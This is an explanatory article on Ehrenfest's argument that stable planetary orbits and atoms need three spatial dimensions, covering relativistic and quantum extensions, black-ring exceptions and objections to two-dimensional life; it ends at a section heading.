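# Ehrenfest's argument that stable orbits and atoms require three dimensions of space

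## What did Ehrenfest show about planetary orbits?

The physicist Paul Ehrenfest, who taught at Leiden, argued that if gravity and electric attraction spread through a space of any dimension the way they spread through ours, a planet has no stable orbit around its sun in a space of four or more dimensions. Niels Bohr's model of the hydrogen atom fails there too. Ehrenfest presented the argument to the Amsterdam academy of sciences on 26 May 1917. A shorter German version followed in 1920, titled *Welche Rolle spielt die Dreidimensionalität des Raumes in den Grundgesetzen der Physik* ("What part does the three-dimensionality of space play in the basic laws of physics?").

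Here n is the number of dimensions of space, excluding time. Only dimensions that are large compared with the system in question count. If space had an extra dimension curled into a circle far smaller than an atom, planets would move just as they do now, and n would still be 3. Relativists usually count time as well, so their five-dimensional spacetime has n = 4.

### Gauss's law and the force between masses

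The force law follows from the number of dimensions by Gauss's law, the rule that the total field through a closed surface depends only on the mass or charge inside it. If lines of force leave a point mass evenly in all directions, the same lines cross every sphere centred on it. In our space, a sphere's surface area grows as r², so the lines thin out as 1/r², which is Newton's inverse-square law. In four-dimensional space, the boundary of a sphere measures 2π²r³, so the force falls as 1/r³. In n dimensions it falls as 1/r^(n−1), which for n = 2 is 1/r.

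The inverse-square law therefore follows from n = 3 only if we assume Gauss's law. The philosopher Craig Callender (2005) points out in *Answers in search of a question* that an inverse-cube force is possible in three-dimensional space, though it would violate Gauss's law.

On the usual reading, Immanuel Kant reasoned in the opposite direction in his first book, in the 1740s. He derived the three dimensions of space from the inverse-square law, and thought God could have chosen a different law and so a different number of dimensions. Caruso and Moreira Xavier dispute this reading in *On Kant's First Insight into the Problem of Space Dimensionality* (2009). The English clergyman William Paley brought orbits into the discussion in *Natural Theology* (1802), where he considered how planets would fare under other laws of attraction. Callender traces the stable-orbit argument back to him.

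### What Ehrenfest was after

According to a conference abstract, *Paul Ehrenfest and the development of Kaluza-Klein theory*, Ehrenfest became interested in dimensions through discussions with the Finnish physicist Gunnar Nordström, who came to Leiden in the summer of 1916. Nordström had recently published a five-dimensional theory meant to unify the forces.

Ehrenfest thought that the question of why space has exactly three dimensions might have no meaning. He wondered whether one can say that space "is" three-dimensional, and what anyone could mean by "the" physics of a four- or seven-dimensional space. He left the question as it was and collected features of physics that single out three dimensions, hoping that a sensible question would emerge once he had enough answers. He called his remarks very elementary and supposed that most readers already knew them individually. The paper does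 not discuss observers or the conditions for life, which later writers brought in. Besides orbits, it covers Bohr's atom, the spreading of waves, and the number of field components. In n dimensions, an electric field has n components and a magnetic field has n(n−1)/2, and the two numbers are equal only when n = 3.

### The test of a small push

Take a planet of unit mass on a circular orbit around a fixed sun that attracts it with a force k/r^(n−1). The pull points straight at the sun, so it cannot change the planet's angular momentum L, the product of distance and sideways speed. A planet that comes closer must therefore move faster sideways. The energy of this sideways motion, L²/2r², works as a barrier against falling in. Adding it to the ordinary potential energy Φ gives the effective potential:

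V(r) = L²/2r² + Φ(r)

The planet moves in and out like a ball rolling over a landscape of the shape V. A circular orbit sits where the landscape is level, which happens when L² = k r^(4−n). Whether the ball stays there depends on the curvature at that point:

V″(r) = 3L²/r⁴ − (n−1)k/r^n = (4−n)k/r^n

For n = 3 the curvature is k/r³, which is positive, so a small push makes the planet oscillate around its circular orbit. For n = 2 the curvature is 2k/r², so orbits are also stable in two-dimensional space. The curvature is zero at n = 4 and negative above it, where a small push sends the planet away from its circular orbit. More generally, a circular orbit under any central force F(r) is stable if r³F(r) increases with distance. In n dimensions r³F equals k r^(4−n), which grows with r below n = 4, stays constant at n = 4 and shrinks above it.

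The curvature only covers small pushes. Ehrenfest took a route that covers large ones too. Conservation of energy and angular momentum gives the planet's inward or outward speed as

(1/r) √(A r² + B r^(4−n) − C²)

where A depends on the energy, B is a positive number set by the attraction, and C depends on the angular momentum. For the planet to swing between a smallest and a largest distance, the expression under the root has to be zero at both and positive in between. At n = 3, with negative energy, it is a downward-opening parabola and has exactly such a stretch. At n = 4 the middle term is a constant, so only A r² varies and the expression crosses zero at most once. For n of 5 or more the middle term falls with distance. The sum of the first two terms then either falls all the way or dips once and rises again, and every stretch where motion is possible runs into the sun or out to infinity.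 Circular orbits still exist in these spaces. Any disturbance, however small, sends the planet along a spiral inward or outward.

In two dimensions (n = 2), the potential energy grows without limit, as the logarithm of the distance. Ehrenfest noted that no finite amount of energy is therefore enough for a planet to escape.

Suppose the speed of a planet on a circular orbit changes by 1% while its direction of motion stays the same.

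| n | Slowed by 1% | Speeded up by 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | swings in to about 98% of its old distance and back | swings out to about 102% and back |
| 3 | swings in to about 96% and back | swings out to about 104% and back |
| 4 | reaches a tenth of its old distance after about 3.3 turns, then falls in | escapes, making about 1.8 turns in all |
| 5 | reaches a tenth of its old distance in about 0.9 of a turn | escapes in about 0.8 of a turn |

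The case n = 4 has an exact solution. If r₀ is the original distance and θ the angle travelled since the push, in radians, the slowed planet follows r = r₀/cosh(0.1425 θ) and the faster one r = r₀/cos(0.1404 θ). The cosine reaches zero at about 11.2 radians, or 1.8 turns, where the faster planet's distance becomes infinite. The slowed planet spirals inward in ever shorter turns, so it reaches the centre after only about 1.13 of its original years.

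In three dimensions, under an exact inverse-square force, a planet swings in and out once per turn and returns to where it started, so its orbit is closed. In the two-dimensional orbits in the table, it makes about 1.41 swings per turn (the square root of 2) and in general traces a rosette that never quite repeats. Ehrenfest recalled a theorem that Joseph Bertrand had proved in 1873. Correctly stated, the theorem is that only two central forces make every bounded orbit close, one proportional to the distance and one inversely proportional to its square. Callender observes that physicists often overstate this result. Other force laws also allow closed orbits, including circles, but not from every starting condition.

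The theorem distinguishes n = 3 from n = 2 by whether orbits close, which has little to do with stability. Mercury's ellipse turns slowly and never closes exactly, yet Mercury has orbited the Sun for billions of years. A rosette orbit in two dimensions would be no less stable, so excluding n = 2 requires some other reason.

### How long does an orbit have to last?

A more awkward objection, from Callender, is that the proofs count an orbit as stable only if it stays between two distances forever, and no real orbit does. Planets formed at some point in the past, and all the evidence concerns orbits that have lasted less than about 15 billion years. In a higher-dimensional space, some planets would crash or escape only after a long time, so a defender of the argument has to show that they could not last 15 billion years. Callender finds that the standard proofs do not show this. He adds that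 even if orbits were generally unstable, we might still live in five dimensions, on a planet that exists because of an unusual starting condition.

The missing demonstration takes a few lines for a single planet and its sun in the mildest case, n = 4. If the planet's angular momentum is below the value for a circular orbit by a small fraction δ, its distance from the sun shrinks as r₀/cosh(√(2δ) θ), where r₀ is the starting distance and θ is the angle the planet has travelled. Over 4.5 billion turns, roughly what the Earth has completed, θ reaches 2.8 × 10¹⁰ radians. The orbit keeps its size only if √(2δ) θ stays below about 1, so δ can be at most about one part in 10²¹. Even with exactly the right angular momentum, a planet with any initial inward speed would keep drifting inward. To keep its orbit's size over the same number of turns, a planet moving at the Earth's 30 kilometres a second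 could have an initial inward speed of at most about a micrometre a second.

At n = 5, the deviation grows exponentially, by a factor of e^(2π), or about 535, with each turn. If a planet on an Earth-sized orbit is shifted by the width of an atom, the deviation is as large as the orbit after about eight turns. For the orbit to last 4.5 billion turns, the starting condition would need to be right to more than 12 billion decimal places.

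So the argument doesn't depend on whether orbits last forever. It is enough that a typical orbit at n = 4 or above breaks up within a few revolutions after a modest disturbance, and real planets constantly disturb one another through gravity. Callender's last point is right in that an extremely lucky start is logically possible, but it is a weak objection because every planet and moon we know of would have needed the same luck.

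### Relativity, and sources that are not round

Ehrenfest worked with Newtonian gravity. Frank Tangherlini (1963), in *Schwarzschild Field in n Dimensions and the Dimensionality of Space Problem*, asked whether general relativity changes the verdict. He generalised the Schwarzschild solution, which describes the field outside a single spherical mass that does not rotate, to n dimensions, and followed the path of a light body in it. For n of 3 or more, and in units where the speed of light is 1, the effective potential becomes

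V(r) = L²/2r² − μ/r^(n−2) − μL²/r^n

with μ proportional to the central mass. The first two terms are Newton's. The third comes from relativity, and it is an additional attraction that grows faster than the other two close to the mass. In three dimensions it spoils the stability of orbits near a black hole, inside three times the horizon radius, and hardly matters further out. For n above 3 it can only make things worse. Tangherlini found that the potential has at most one level point outside the mass, and that it is always a hilltop. The knife-edge at n = 4 disappears too: with enough angular momentum there is one circular orbit, plainly unstable, and with less there is none.

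This result holds for a spherical, static source, which is a good approximation of the Sun for calculating Mercury's orbit. Since 2010, several physicists have studied sources of other shapes, mostly for n = 4, and found stable orbits.

The first of these sources is the black ring, a rotating black hole whose horizon is ring-shaped instead of spherical. It is a solution of Einstein's equations in five-dimensional spacetime. In *Stable Bound Orbits around Black Rings* (2010), Igata, Ishihara and Takamori described the ring's thickness by a number between 0 and 1 and searched for stable orbits by looking for minima of the effective potential. Rings thinner than 1/3 have stable orbits of any size. Between 1/3 and about 0.654, the stable orbits fill only a limited region, and thicker rings have none. The orbits lie on or near the ring's axis, away from its plane. Some are circles, but most spiral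 around a doughnut-shaped surface. In *Stable Bound Orbits of Massless Particles around a Black Ring* (2013), the same three physicists reported that even light can stay in a stable orbit around such a ring. They knew of no earlier example, in any number of dimensions, for a source in otherwise flat surroundings.

Igata and colleagues explain why the ring's shape can affect even a distant planet. When n = 4, the gravitational attraction and the barrier from sideways motion both vary as 1/r², so they nearly cancel for a suitable angular momentum. A much smaller 1/r⁴ term remains, and its sign depends on the shape of the source. The sign for a sphere rules out a valley, but a thin ring gives the opposite sign.

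Two black holes can have the same effect. Igata and Tomizawa (2020), in *Stable circular orbits in higher-dimensional multi-black hole spacetimes*, studied a pair with equal masses and electric charges of the same sign, whose repulsion exactly balances gravity, so the holes stay at rest. At n = 4, the stable circular orbits depend on a, which is half the distance between the holes in units fixed by their mass. If a is at least √3 (about 1.73), the orbits extend from an innermost one to infinity. If a is between 1.13 and 1.73, they occupy a finite band, and if a is smaller, there are none. For n from 5 to 9, Igata and Tomizawa found no stable circular orbits at any separation, but they caution that the horizons of these solutions are singular, which may affect the result.

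Newtonian gravity already shows most of this. Suppose a planet circles two equal masses that are 2a apart, in the plane halfway between them and at distance r from their midpoint. At n = 4, r³F is proportional to r⁴/(r² + a²)², which always increases with r, so the orbit is stable against inward and outward pushes. The orbit is also stable against pushes out of the plane, towards either mass, if r is greater than √3 a. At n = 5, stability against inward and outward pushes requires r to be less than 2a, but stability against pushes out of the plane requires r to be greater than 2a, so no circular orbit in that plane meets both conditions.

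There are also exceptions beyond n = 4. Igata and Tomizawa mention stable orbits around black rings in more than five spacetime dimensions, around some black holes that spin extremely fast, and in cases where space is curved far from the black hole. It is therefore false that stable orbits are always impossible in four or more dimensions of space. Ehrenfest and Tangherlini's proofs apply to the field of a single round body.

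For anything like a solar system, the correction is small. If a planet at n = 4 orbits in the plane halfway between two masses, ten times as far from the midpoint as either mass is, the Newtonian formula implies that it will escape if its speed rises by 0.5%. If it is a hundred times as far from the midpoint as either mass, 0.005% is enough. In three-dimensional space, a planet on a circular orbit around a star would have to go 41% faster to escape.

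## Would atoms hold together in four or more dimensions?

Electric charges obey Gauss's law just as masses do, so an electron in n dimensions is pulled towards the nucleus by a force k/r^(n−1), where k now depends on the two charges. An electron that moved like a planet would therefore have no stable orbit for n of 4 or more. This does not settle whether atoms would hold together, because classical physics also predicts that atoms collapse in three dimensions, where a circling electron should radiate its energy away. Quantum physics prevents that collapse and might conceivably prevent collapse in four dimensions too.

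### Bohr's atom in n dimensions

In 1917, nine years before Erwin Schrödinger published his wave equation, Ehrenfest could test the idea only on Bohr's model. In that model, an electron can circle the nucleus only if its angular momentum is a whole multiple of ħ, which is Planck's constant divided by 2π. So L = jħ, where j is 1, 2, 3 and so on. For an electron of mass m, a circular orbit then requires

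r^(n−4) = mk/(jħ)²

The electron's energy on this orbit is (n−4)k/(2(n−2)r^(n−2)), counting an electron at rest far from the nucleus as zero.

| n | Radius of orbit j | Energy of orbit j |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | grows as j² | negative: −13.6/j² electronvolts in hydrogen |
| 4 | any radius, or no orbit at all | zero |
| 5 | shrinks as 1/j² | positive, grows as j⁶ |
| 6 | shrinks as 1/j | positive, grows as j⁴ |

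At n = 3 this gives the ordinary hydrogen atom, whose smallest orbit has a radius of 0.053 nanometres. At n = 4 the radius drops out of the equation, which Ehrenfest called a very bad degeneration. An orbit exists only if mk equals (jħ)² for some whole number j, and then any radius is allowed.

Above n = 4, the orbits crowd towards the nucleus as j grows, and an electron on any of them has more energy than one that has escaped. An atom emits light when its electron drops from one orbit to another, and the light's frequency is proportional to the energy difference. In three dimensions, the lines of a spectral series crowd towards a limiting frequency, but above n = 4 the energies have no upper limit, so the frequencies in a series increase without limit.

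### Squeezing the electron's wave

In modern quantum mechanics, the electron is a wave spread around the nucleus. In a bound state, the electron stays near the nucleus, and the ground state is the bound state with the lowest energy. An atom with no ground state can lose energy without limit.

Tangherlini studied the quantum atom in 1963. According to *On the Existence of Hydrogen Atoms in Higher Dimensional Euclidean Spaces* (Caruso, Martins and Oguri, 2012), he argued from the stability of orbits, without solving Schrödinger's equation, that the energy levels pile up towards minus infinity. In *On the existence of atoms in n-dimensional space* (1971), Gurevich and Mostepanenko also found no lower limit to the energy.

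A scaling argument shows why. Take any wave, with kinetic energy T and potential energy −U, and squeeze it towards the nucleus by a factor s. A narrower wave varies more steeply, so its kinetic energy rises by s². The attraction varies as 1/r^(n−2), so its contribution rises by s^(n−2). The total is

E(s) = s²T − s^(n−2)U

At n = 3 the attraction grows only as s. Squeezing the wave lowers its total energy until s = U/2T and raises it after that, because the kinetic energy then grows faster than the attraction. Every shape of wave therefore has a size at which its energy is lowest, and solving the equation for hydrogen shows that no shape has an energy below −13.6 electronvolts. For n of 5 or more, the attraction grows at least as s³ and eventually exceeds the kinetic energy, however weak the attraction is. A narrow enough wave then has an energy below any chosen value, so there is no ground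 state.

At n = 4 both terms grow as s², and E = s²(T − U). What matters then is whether any wave has U greater than T. An inequality that the mathematician G. H. Hardy found gives the answer. In four dimensions, for every wave ψ,

∫|∇ψ|² ≥ ∫|ψ|²/r²

Here ∇ψ measures how steeply the wave varies. The kinetic energy T is ħ²/2m times the left side, and U is k/2 times the integral on the right. If k is less than ħ²/m, U can never exceed T and no wave has negative energy. If k is greater, some waves have negative energy, and squeezing such a wave lowers its energy without limit. The threshold k = ħ²/m is also the value at which Bohr's rule allows an orbit with j = 1.

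Bureš and Siegl (2014), in *Hydrogen atom in space with a compactified extra dimension*, proved both halves of this result. Below the threshold, hydrogen has no bound states and is permanently ionised. Above it, hydrogen has infinitely many bound states but no lowest one. If the attraction is twice the threshold value, each level is about 535 times as deep as the one above it. We cannot infer from our own world which case would apply, because k has different units in four dimensions and its three-dimensional value does not carry over.

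Many accounts merge these two failures. Tegmark (1997), in *On the dimensionality of spacetime*, writes that hydrogen has no bound states for n above 3, and then that it has no ground state but has states of arbitrarily negative energy. At n = 4, only one of these can be true. *The Degree of Fine-Tuning in our Universe -- and Others* (2019) says there is no lowest energy for any n above 3, but at n = 4 this is true only for strong attraction.

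Braga and D'Andrea, in *Bound states for one-electron atoms in higher dimensions*, made the opposite mistake and concluded that there are no bound states, however strong the attraction. They looked for power-series solutions and found none. But under strong attraction the wave oscillates faster and faster towards the nucleus, and no ordinary power series describes it. Caruso and colleagues rightly warn that failing to find a power series does not prove that no solution exists.

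Their result also differs from Tangherlini's. They solved the equation numerically for n from 5 to 10 and reported stable states with positive energy, in which a barrier around the nucleus confines the electron, but they found none at n = 4. This is weak evidence for atoms, because an electron with positive energy can leak out through the barrier, and the scaling argument shows that it can also fall inwards without limit. The reported energies may reflect the range of distances in the computation rather than the atom. At n = 5 the four lowest levels are 0.31, 1.77, 4.39 and 8.16 electronvolts, and their square roots are almost evenly spaced, as they would be for an electron in an empty box about 0.8 nanometres wide.

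### Fast electrons and nuclei with a size

A tightly squeezed electron moves at nearly the speed of light, and squeezing it into a region s times narrower then raises its kinetic energy only by a factor of s. At n = 4 the attraction grows by s², so it outgrows the kinetic energy however weak it is. Relativity thus removes the threshold, and a four-dimensional atom with a point nucleus has no ground state. In *Does Dirac equation for a generalized Coulomb-like potential … admit any solution?*, Caruso, Martins and colleagues (2014) searched numerically for states of the relativistic atom with zero orbital angular momentum, for n from 4 to 10, and found none. They also reclassified the positive-energy states of the earlier paper as confined rather than bound.

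In three dimensions, the attraction and the relativistic kinetic energy both grow in inverse proportion to the atom's size, so our own atoms collapse only above a threshold nuclear charge. For a point nucleus, that threshold is about 137 protons. Electrons in graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, behave as if they had no mass and reach a similar threshold at much smaller charges. *Fractatomic Physics* (Nghiem and Phan, 2025) cites an experiment that produced this kind of collapse around an artificial nucleus made of five pairs of calcium atoms.

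Real nuclei, however, have a finite size. Inside a nucleus of radius b the attraction stops growing, so the energy has a lower limit. For n of 5 or more, this still does not produce atoms like ours. If the nucleus is large compared with the length (mk/ħ²)^(1/(n−4)), it cannot hold an electron. If it is small, it can, but in the ground state the electron spends most of its time in or next to the nucleus. Such an atom has no outer electrons to share with its neighbours, so it could hardly support anything like our chemistry.

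At n = 4, a nucleus of finite size could hold an atom together if k is above the threshold. Below the threshold, it still cannot bind a slow electron, because its finite size only weakens the attraction. Just above the threshold, the ground state can be far larger than the nucleus. If the charge sits on the surface of the nucleus and k exceeds the threshold by 10%, Schrödinger's equation gives an atom several thousand times as wide as its nucleus. At twice the threshold, the atom is only about five times as wide. The attraction grows with the charge of the nucleus, so only elements whose charge is just above the threshold would have atoms much larger than their nuclei. The calculation also assumes a slow electron, which would require a nuclear radius of at least about 4 × 10⁻¹³ metres, more than 400 times that of a proton.

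New physics at short distances could also stop the collapse, as a finite nucleus does. Tegmark left this possibility open for n = 4, and suggested looking at quantum corrections to the 1/r² potential or at particles that are strings instead of points. Any such correction would have to stop the collapse at a distance much larger than a nucleus to give atoms like ours.

### Dimensions that are not whole numbers

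The scaling argument also works in a space of 3.9 dimensions, where atoms still have a ground state, but their orbits would be much more widely spaced than in three dimensions. Under Bohr's rule, the radius of the jth orbit grows as j^(2/(4−n)) for n below 4, so the second orbit is 4 times as wide as the first at n = 3, 16 times at n = 3.5 and about a million times at n = 3.9.

Nghiem and Phan extend this to fractals, shapes with similar detail at every scale. The volume of a ball of radius r grows as r to the power D_v, and its surface grows as r to the power D_s. In ordinary space D_s is D_v − 1, but a fractal can have other combinations. If both the electron and the electric field are confined to the fractal, atoms are stable when D_v/D_s is above the critical value of 4/3, which corresponds to n = 4 in ordinary space. If only the electron is confined to the fractal and the field spreads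 through ordinary three-dimensional space, atoms are stable when D_v − D_s is above 1/2.

A sample of natural soil has D_v = 1.79 and D_s = 1.48, which is below both. An atom can thus become unstable in a space with fewer than two dimensions, if the space is ragged enough. Nghiem and Phan propose building an artificial lattice with such a structure and placing a nucleus in it, though they treat their fractal mathematics as a heuristic. In all these cases, stability depends on how fast the attraction grows under squeezing compared with the kinetic energy, and the number of dimensions matters only through its effect on those two rates.

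### Which law should stay the same?

This result is open to challenge because both rates depend on which laws of our world we carry over to other dimensions. In *Is there a stable hydrogen atom in higher dimensions?* (1999), Burgbacher, Lämmerzahl and Macías kept the 1/r potential in every dimension and gave up Gauss's law. The attraction then grows only as s, whatever n is, so atoms always have a ground state.

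If the electric potential still falls as 1/r in a space of n dimensions, hydrogen's lowest energy is −13.6 × 4/(n−1)² electronvolts, or −6.05 at n = 4 and −3.40 at n = 5. At n = 5 the atom has the same energy levels as ours, except that the lowest is missing. Burgbacher and colleagues concluded that spectroscopy proves that our space is three-dimensional. A gravitational potential that fell as 1/r would also give planets stable orbits in higher dimensions.

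Defenders of Ehrenfest's result usually appeal to the idea that laws in other dimensions should be as similar to ours as possible, which John Barrow and Frank Tipler called the principle of similarity in *The Anthropic Cosmological Principle* (1986). But the principle does not specify which similarities matter. Ehrenfest kept the equation for the field and let the force change, while Burgbacher and his colleagues kept the force and changed the equation. In *Life and space dimensionality* (2016), Caruso adds that nobody can show that the equation for the gravitational potential must still contain second derivatives in other dimensions.

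As a third option, *Still learning about space dimensionality* (2020) considers an atom in which the electron's kinetic energy contains a repeated Laplacian, the sum of second derivatives in Schrödinger's equation. If the Laplacian acts twice, kinetic energy grows as s⁴ when the atom is squeezed by a factor of s. The attraction from Gauss's law grows more slowly than that at n = 4 and n = 5, so these atoms have a ground state there too.

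Callender concludes that there are no grounds for choosing between Ehrenfest and Burgbacher. In three dimensions, Gauss's law and the inverse-square force follow from each other under mild assumptions, so evidence for one supports the other. To say which is more basic, physicists would need a theory in which the number of dimensions can vary, and in his view they have only intuitions. Caruso and Moreira Xavier (1987), in *On the Physical Problem of Spatial Dimensions*, tried to avoid this difficulty by using the thermodynamics of radiation to derive a law for every number of dimensions, then applying it to neutron diffraction. Callender replies that they still assume classical thermodynamics holds in any number of dimensions.

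One reason to keep Gauss's law is that the 1/r potential that Burgbacher and his colleagues chose instead complicates the field equation. To get that potential in n dimensions, the Laplacian has to act (n−1)/2 times. At n = 5 this gives an equation with fourth derivatives. At n = 4 the Laplacian would have to act one and a half times, which makes the equation non-local, meaning that it ties the potential at one point directly to its values far away. The usual reason is weaker. Caruso and colleagues argue that Gauss's law goes with the conservation of charge, but this isn't decisive, because Burgbacher and his colleagues still have a conserved flux of a quantity related to the field.

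Atoms could hold together in four dimensions if the fourth is curled up tightly enough. Suppose space has a fourth dimension in the form of a circle of radius R. Lines of force can wind around the circle, so a single charge acts like an endless row of charges 2πR apart. Bureš and Siegl used Gauss's law to add up the potentials of the charges in this row. Close to the charge, the total potential varies as 1/r², as in four dimensions, and far away as 1/r, as in three. Atoms are stable if R is less than a quarter of the Bohr radius, or about 1.3 × 10⁻¹¹ metres. In Bureš (2015), *Energy spectrum of the hydrogen atom in a space with one compactified extra dimension*, a numerical calculation at exactly that radius shows the ground state bound at least 8% more tightly than in ordinary hydrogen.

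Gauss's law thus connects three-dimensional physics to four-dimensional physics as the circle grows. A 1/r potential for each charge in the row would not make this connection, because the force far away would fall as 1/r instead of the familiar 1/r² that should return there.

This partly meets Callender's demand, because theories with curled-up dimensions allow the effective number of dimensions to vary. These theories remain speculative, but one version allows a 1/r electric potential in a space with more than three dimensions. As Braga and D'Andrea note, electric fields may be confined to a three-dimensional surface while gravity spreads through more dimensions. But if electrons are confined to the same surface, the atoms they form are three-dimensional.

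## What rules out two dimensions?

Ehrenfest's argument does not rule out two dimensions. If gravity obeys Gauss's law, planets have stable orbits at n = 2, and atoms hold together. Squeezing an atom lowers its potential energy only logarithmically, while its kinetic energy rises much faster, so there is always a ground state. Ehrenfest noted that no finite energy could free the electron, so the frequencies in a spectral series would rise without limit. Showing that observers need exactly three dimensions therefore requires a different argument against two.

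Digestion does not rule out two dimensions, since an animal can take in food and expel waste through the same opening, as jellyfish do. A popular argument to the contrary is that a gut running from mouth to anus would cut a two-dimensional animal in half. Stephen Hawking used this argument in talks, and the physicist Michio Kaku used it in his book *Hyperspace*. Efthimiou and Spector rightly call it too hasty in *A Collection of Exercises in Two-Dimensional Physics Part I*.

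From the late 1970s, the Canadian computer scientist Alexander Dewdney worked out the physics, chemistry and biology of an imaginary two-dimensional universe, the planiverse. Gardner (1980) described it to a wide audience in *The pleasures of doing science and technology in the planiverse*. In Dewdney's animals, an isolated cell opens its membrane in only one place at a time, but a cell inside a tissue can have several openings because its neighbours hold it together.

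Chemistry in two dimensions would certainly be poorer, since the bonds of a molecule could not cross. Sources disagree about chirality, the difference between left-handed and right-handed forms of a molecule, which matters greatly in biology. Silver (2026), in *Beyond Popular Science*, says molecules would lose their chirality, while the physicist James Scargill (2019), in *Existence of Life in 2 + 1 Dimensions*, expects chiral molecules to be more common. Simple geometry supports Scargill. A flat letter L can be turned over in our space to match its mirror image, but not in a plane. An atom bonded to three different partners would therefore be chiral in a plane, whereas a carbon atom in our space needs four.

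### Nerves that cannot cross

A more serious objection, made by the British mathematician Gerald Whitrow in the 1950s, is that a two-dimensional brain would be too simple for intelligence. In three dimensions, nerve fibres can connect every pair of cells, however many there are, without touching one another. Barrow and Tipler quote him as saying that in a plane this is possible for at most four cells.

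The limit follows from a formula of Leonhard Euler's. If a connected network of V points and E links lies in a plane without crossings, it divides the plane into F regions, counting the outside, and V − E + F = 2. Each region has at least three links along its border, and each link borders at most two regions, so 3F is at most 2E. Combining the two gives

E ≤ 3V − 6

Four points need six links to connect every pair, and the formula allows six. Five points need ten links, but the formula allows only nine. A thousand points form 499,500 pairs but can have at most 2,994 links.

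Tangherlini suggested placing the cells on a surface with holes through it. On the surface of a doughnut, for example, seven points can each be linked to all the others without any links crossing. Dewdney's solution works in an ordinary plane. Where two fibres meet, he puts a junction that passes both signals on. The simplest junction lets impulses through in turn, like a road crossing. Dewdney accepted that minds built this way would be slower, because impulses would be interrupted more often.

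A junction can also handle both signals at once. An exclusive-or gate gives 1 if its two inputs differ and 0 if they are the same. Suppose one signal arrives on an upper wire and another on a lower wire, and a middle gate compares them. An upper gate then compares the upper signal with the middle gate's output, and a lower gate does the same with the lower signal.

| Upper and lower signals in | Middle gate | Upper and lower signals out |
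|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 and 0 |
| 0 and 1 | 1 | 1 and 0 |
| 1 and 0 | 1 | 0 and 1 |
| 1 and 1 | 0 | 1 and 1 |

The signals have changed places without any wires crossing. Stuart Gathman, who describes this circuit from Dewdney's book *The Planiverse*, adds that each exclusive-or gate can be made of four simpler gates, also without crossings. Every gate has its own small battery, so the circuit needs no power lines.

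The three gates work only if both signals are present at the same time, which is difficult for brief nerve impulses. Stevens, in *Computing with Planar Toppling Domino Arrangements*, shows how to avoid this difficulty using lines of dominoes. They can carry out any fixed logical function without one line passing over another, and the inputs can arrive at any time and in any order. Each arrangement works only once before someone has to set the dominoes up again.

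Whitrow's argument therefore fails as a proof. Barrow and Tipler still doubted that such a network could serve as a real nervous system, because a nervous system should be able to repair itself after an occasional fault. The exclusive-or junction is fragile. If its middle gate gets stuck at 0, each signal ends up where the other should have gone. But the mathematician Péter Gács has since proved that even a one-dimensional row of computing cells can keep correcting random errors if they are rare enough. Replacing dead cells is a separate, biological problem.

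### How brain-like can a planar network be?

With crossover junctions, a planar brain could in principle compute anything. Scargill asked whether planar networks can resemble real brains even without such junctions. He studied three families of random planar graphs, networks that can be drawn in a plane without crossings. One family was uniform, one was self-similar, meaning that its parts resembled the whole, and one was built from cycles, or closed loops of links. The uniform and self-similar graphs had about 1,000 to 100,000 points, and the cycle-based graphs had about 2,000 to a million.

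He tested the graphs for properties that neuroscientists have found in brains and think are important for how brains work. One is the small-world property, which means that a point's neighbours tend to be linked to each other, yet a short path connects almost any two points. Another is hierarchy, with small groups of cells nested inside larger ones.

The third property concerns how activity spreads. Suppose each active cell has some chance of activating its neighbours. If the chance is low, activity soon dies out, and if it is high, activity takes over the network. Near the threshold between these cases, activity lasts a long time without taking over, and many neuroscientists think brains operate there. In a simple network the threshold is a single value, which a brain would have to hit precisely. In some networks, especially hierarchical ones, similar behaviour occurs over a range of values,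 so a brain would need much less precision.

All three families were small-world, but only the cycle-based family showed this extended near-critical behaviour. That one family refutes the claim that a planar network can never have these properties. It does not show that such a network could think, and the graphs specify only which points are linked, not how long the links are. A disc of a million equal cells is about 1,100 cells wide, so crossing it in a few links requires long fibres, which no other fibre can cross.

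Planar networks also have far fewer links, because Euler's formula limits the average to just under 6 per point. Scargill compares this with about 23 in the worm *C. elegans*, which has only 302 nerve cells, and about 1,000 in the human brain.

Crossover junctions could allow denser wiring in two dimensions, but they would require many extra gates. A theorem on the number of crossings in a drawing implies that a network with an average of 23 links per point has at least about 50 crossings per point when drawn in a plane. With 1,000 links per point, the minimum is about 4 million. At three gates per crossing, a planar copy of the worm's nervous system would need at least 150 extra gates for each nerve cell, and a copy of a human brain at least about 13 million. A two-dimensional animal would have no reason to copy either, but three dimensions allow equally dense wiring without these extra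 gates.

Planar networks also have a bottleneck. Richard Lipton and Robert Tarjan proved in 1979 that removing at most 2.83√V points can split any planar network of V points into parts that each contain no more than two-thirds of the original points. For a million cells, that is at most about 2,800, or 0.3% of the total. Crossover junctions don't help, because they consist of cells in the same plane. But a cube of a million cells has only 10,000 in its middle layer, so at this size the plane's bottleneck is narrower by a factor of less than four.

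### Gravity without attraction

The stability of orbits at n = 2 depends on assuming Newtonian gravity with Gauss's law. In general relativity, however, bodies at rest in a two-dimensional space do not attract each other. Tegmark credits the physicist John Wheeler with emphasising this objection.

With two dimensions of space and one of time, the curvature of spacetime has only six independent components at each point, and the matter at that point fixes all six, so spacetime has no curvature where there is no matter. With three dimensions of space, curvature has 20 independent components, and local matter fixes only 10 of them. The rest can be present in empty space, where they carry the influence of distant masses and gravitational waves.

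A mass still changes the space around it. The effect is like cutting a wedge out of a sheet of paper and joining the edges to make a cone. Two objects that pass on opposite sides of the tip along parallel paths will meet beyond it, even though neither feels a force. But an object at rest stays at rest, so there are no Newtonian orbits, and gravity could not gather gas into stars and planets.

Scargill avoids this by using a different theory, in which gravity is a scalar field, meaning a single number at each point of spacetime. This theory gives an attraction at n = 2, with stable orbits. However, it also produces a naked singularity, a place where the theory breaks down and that is not hidden behind a horizon. The theory cannot predict what would come out of the singularity, so it is at best incomplete. Scargill also lists alternatives to this theory.

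Scalar gravity fails as a description of our own world because its simplest versions wrongly predict that the Sun does not bend light. But a two-dimensional world need not match our observations. As with atoms, the result depends on which feature of our physics is kept, and Burgbacher and his colleagues kept a different one from Ehrenfest. Planetary systems are impossible at n = 2 under Einstein's equations but possible under Gauss's law. The objection to two dimensions therefore holds only if there is a reason to keep Einstein's equations in particular.

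If we keep Gauss's law instead, a two-dimensional universe must eventually stop expanding and start contracting, however much matter it contains, according to a calculation by Dewdney that Gardner reports. The reversal need not threaten life, because the stopping distance grows exponentially with the initial energy. An object that leaves a central mass at ten times the speed of a circular orbit would travel about 5 × 10²¹ times its starting distance before turning back.

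### Waves that linger

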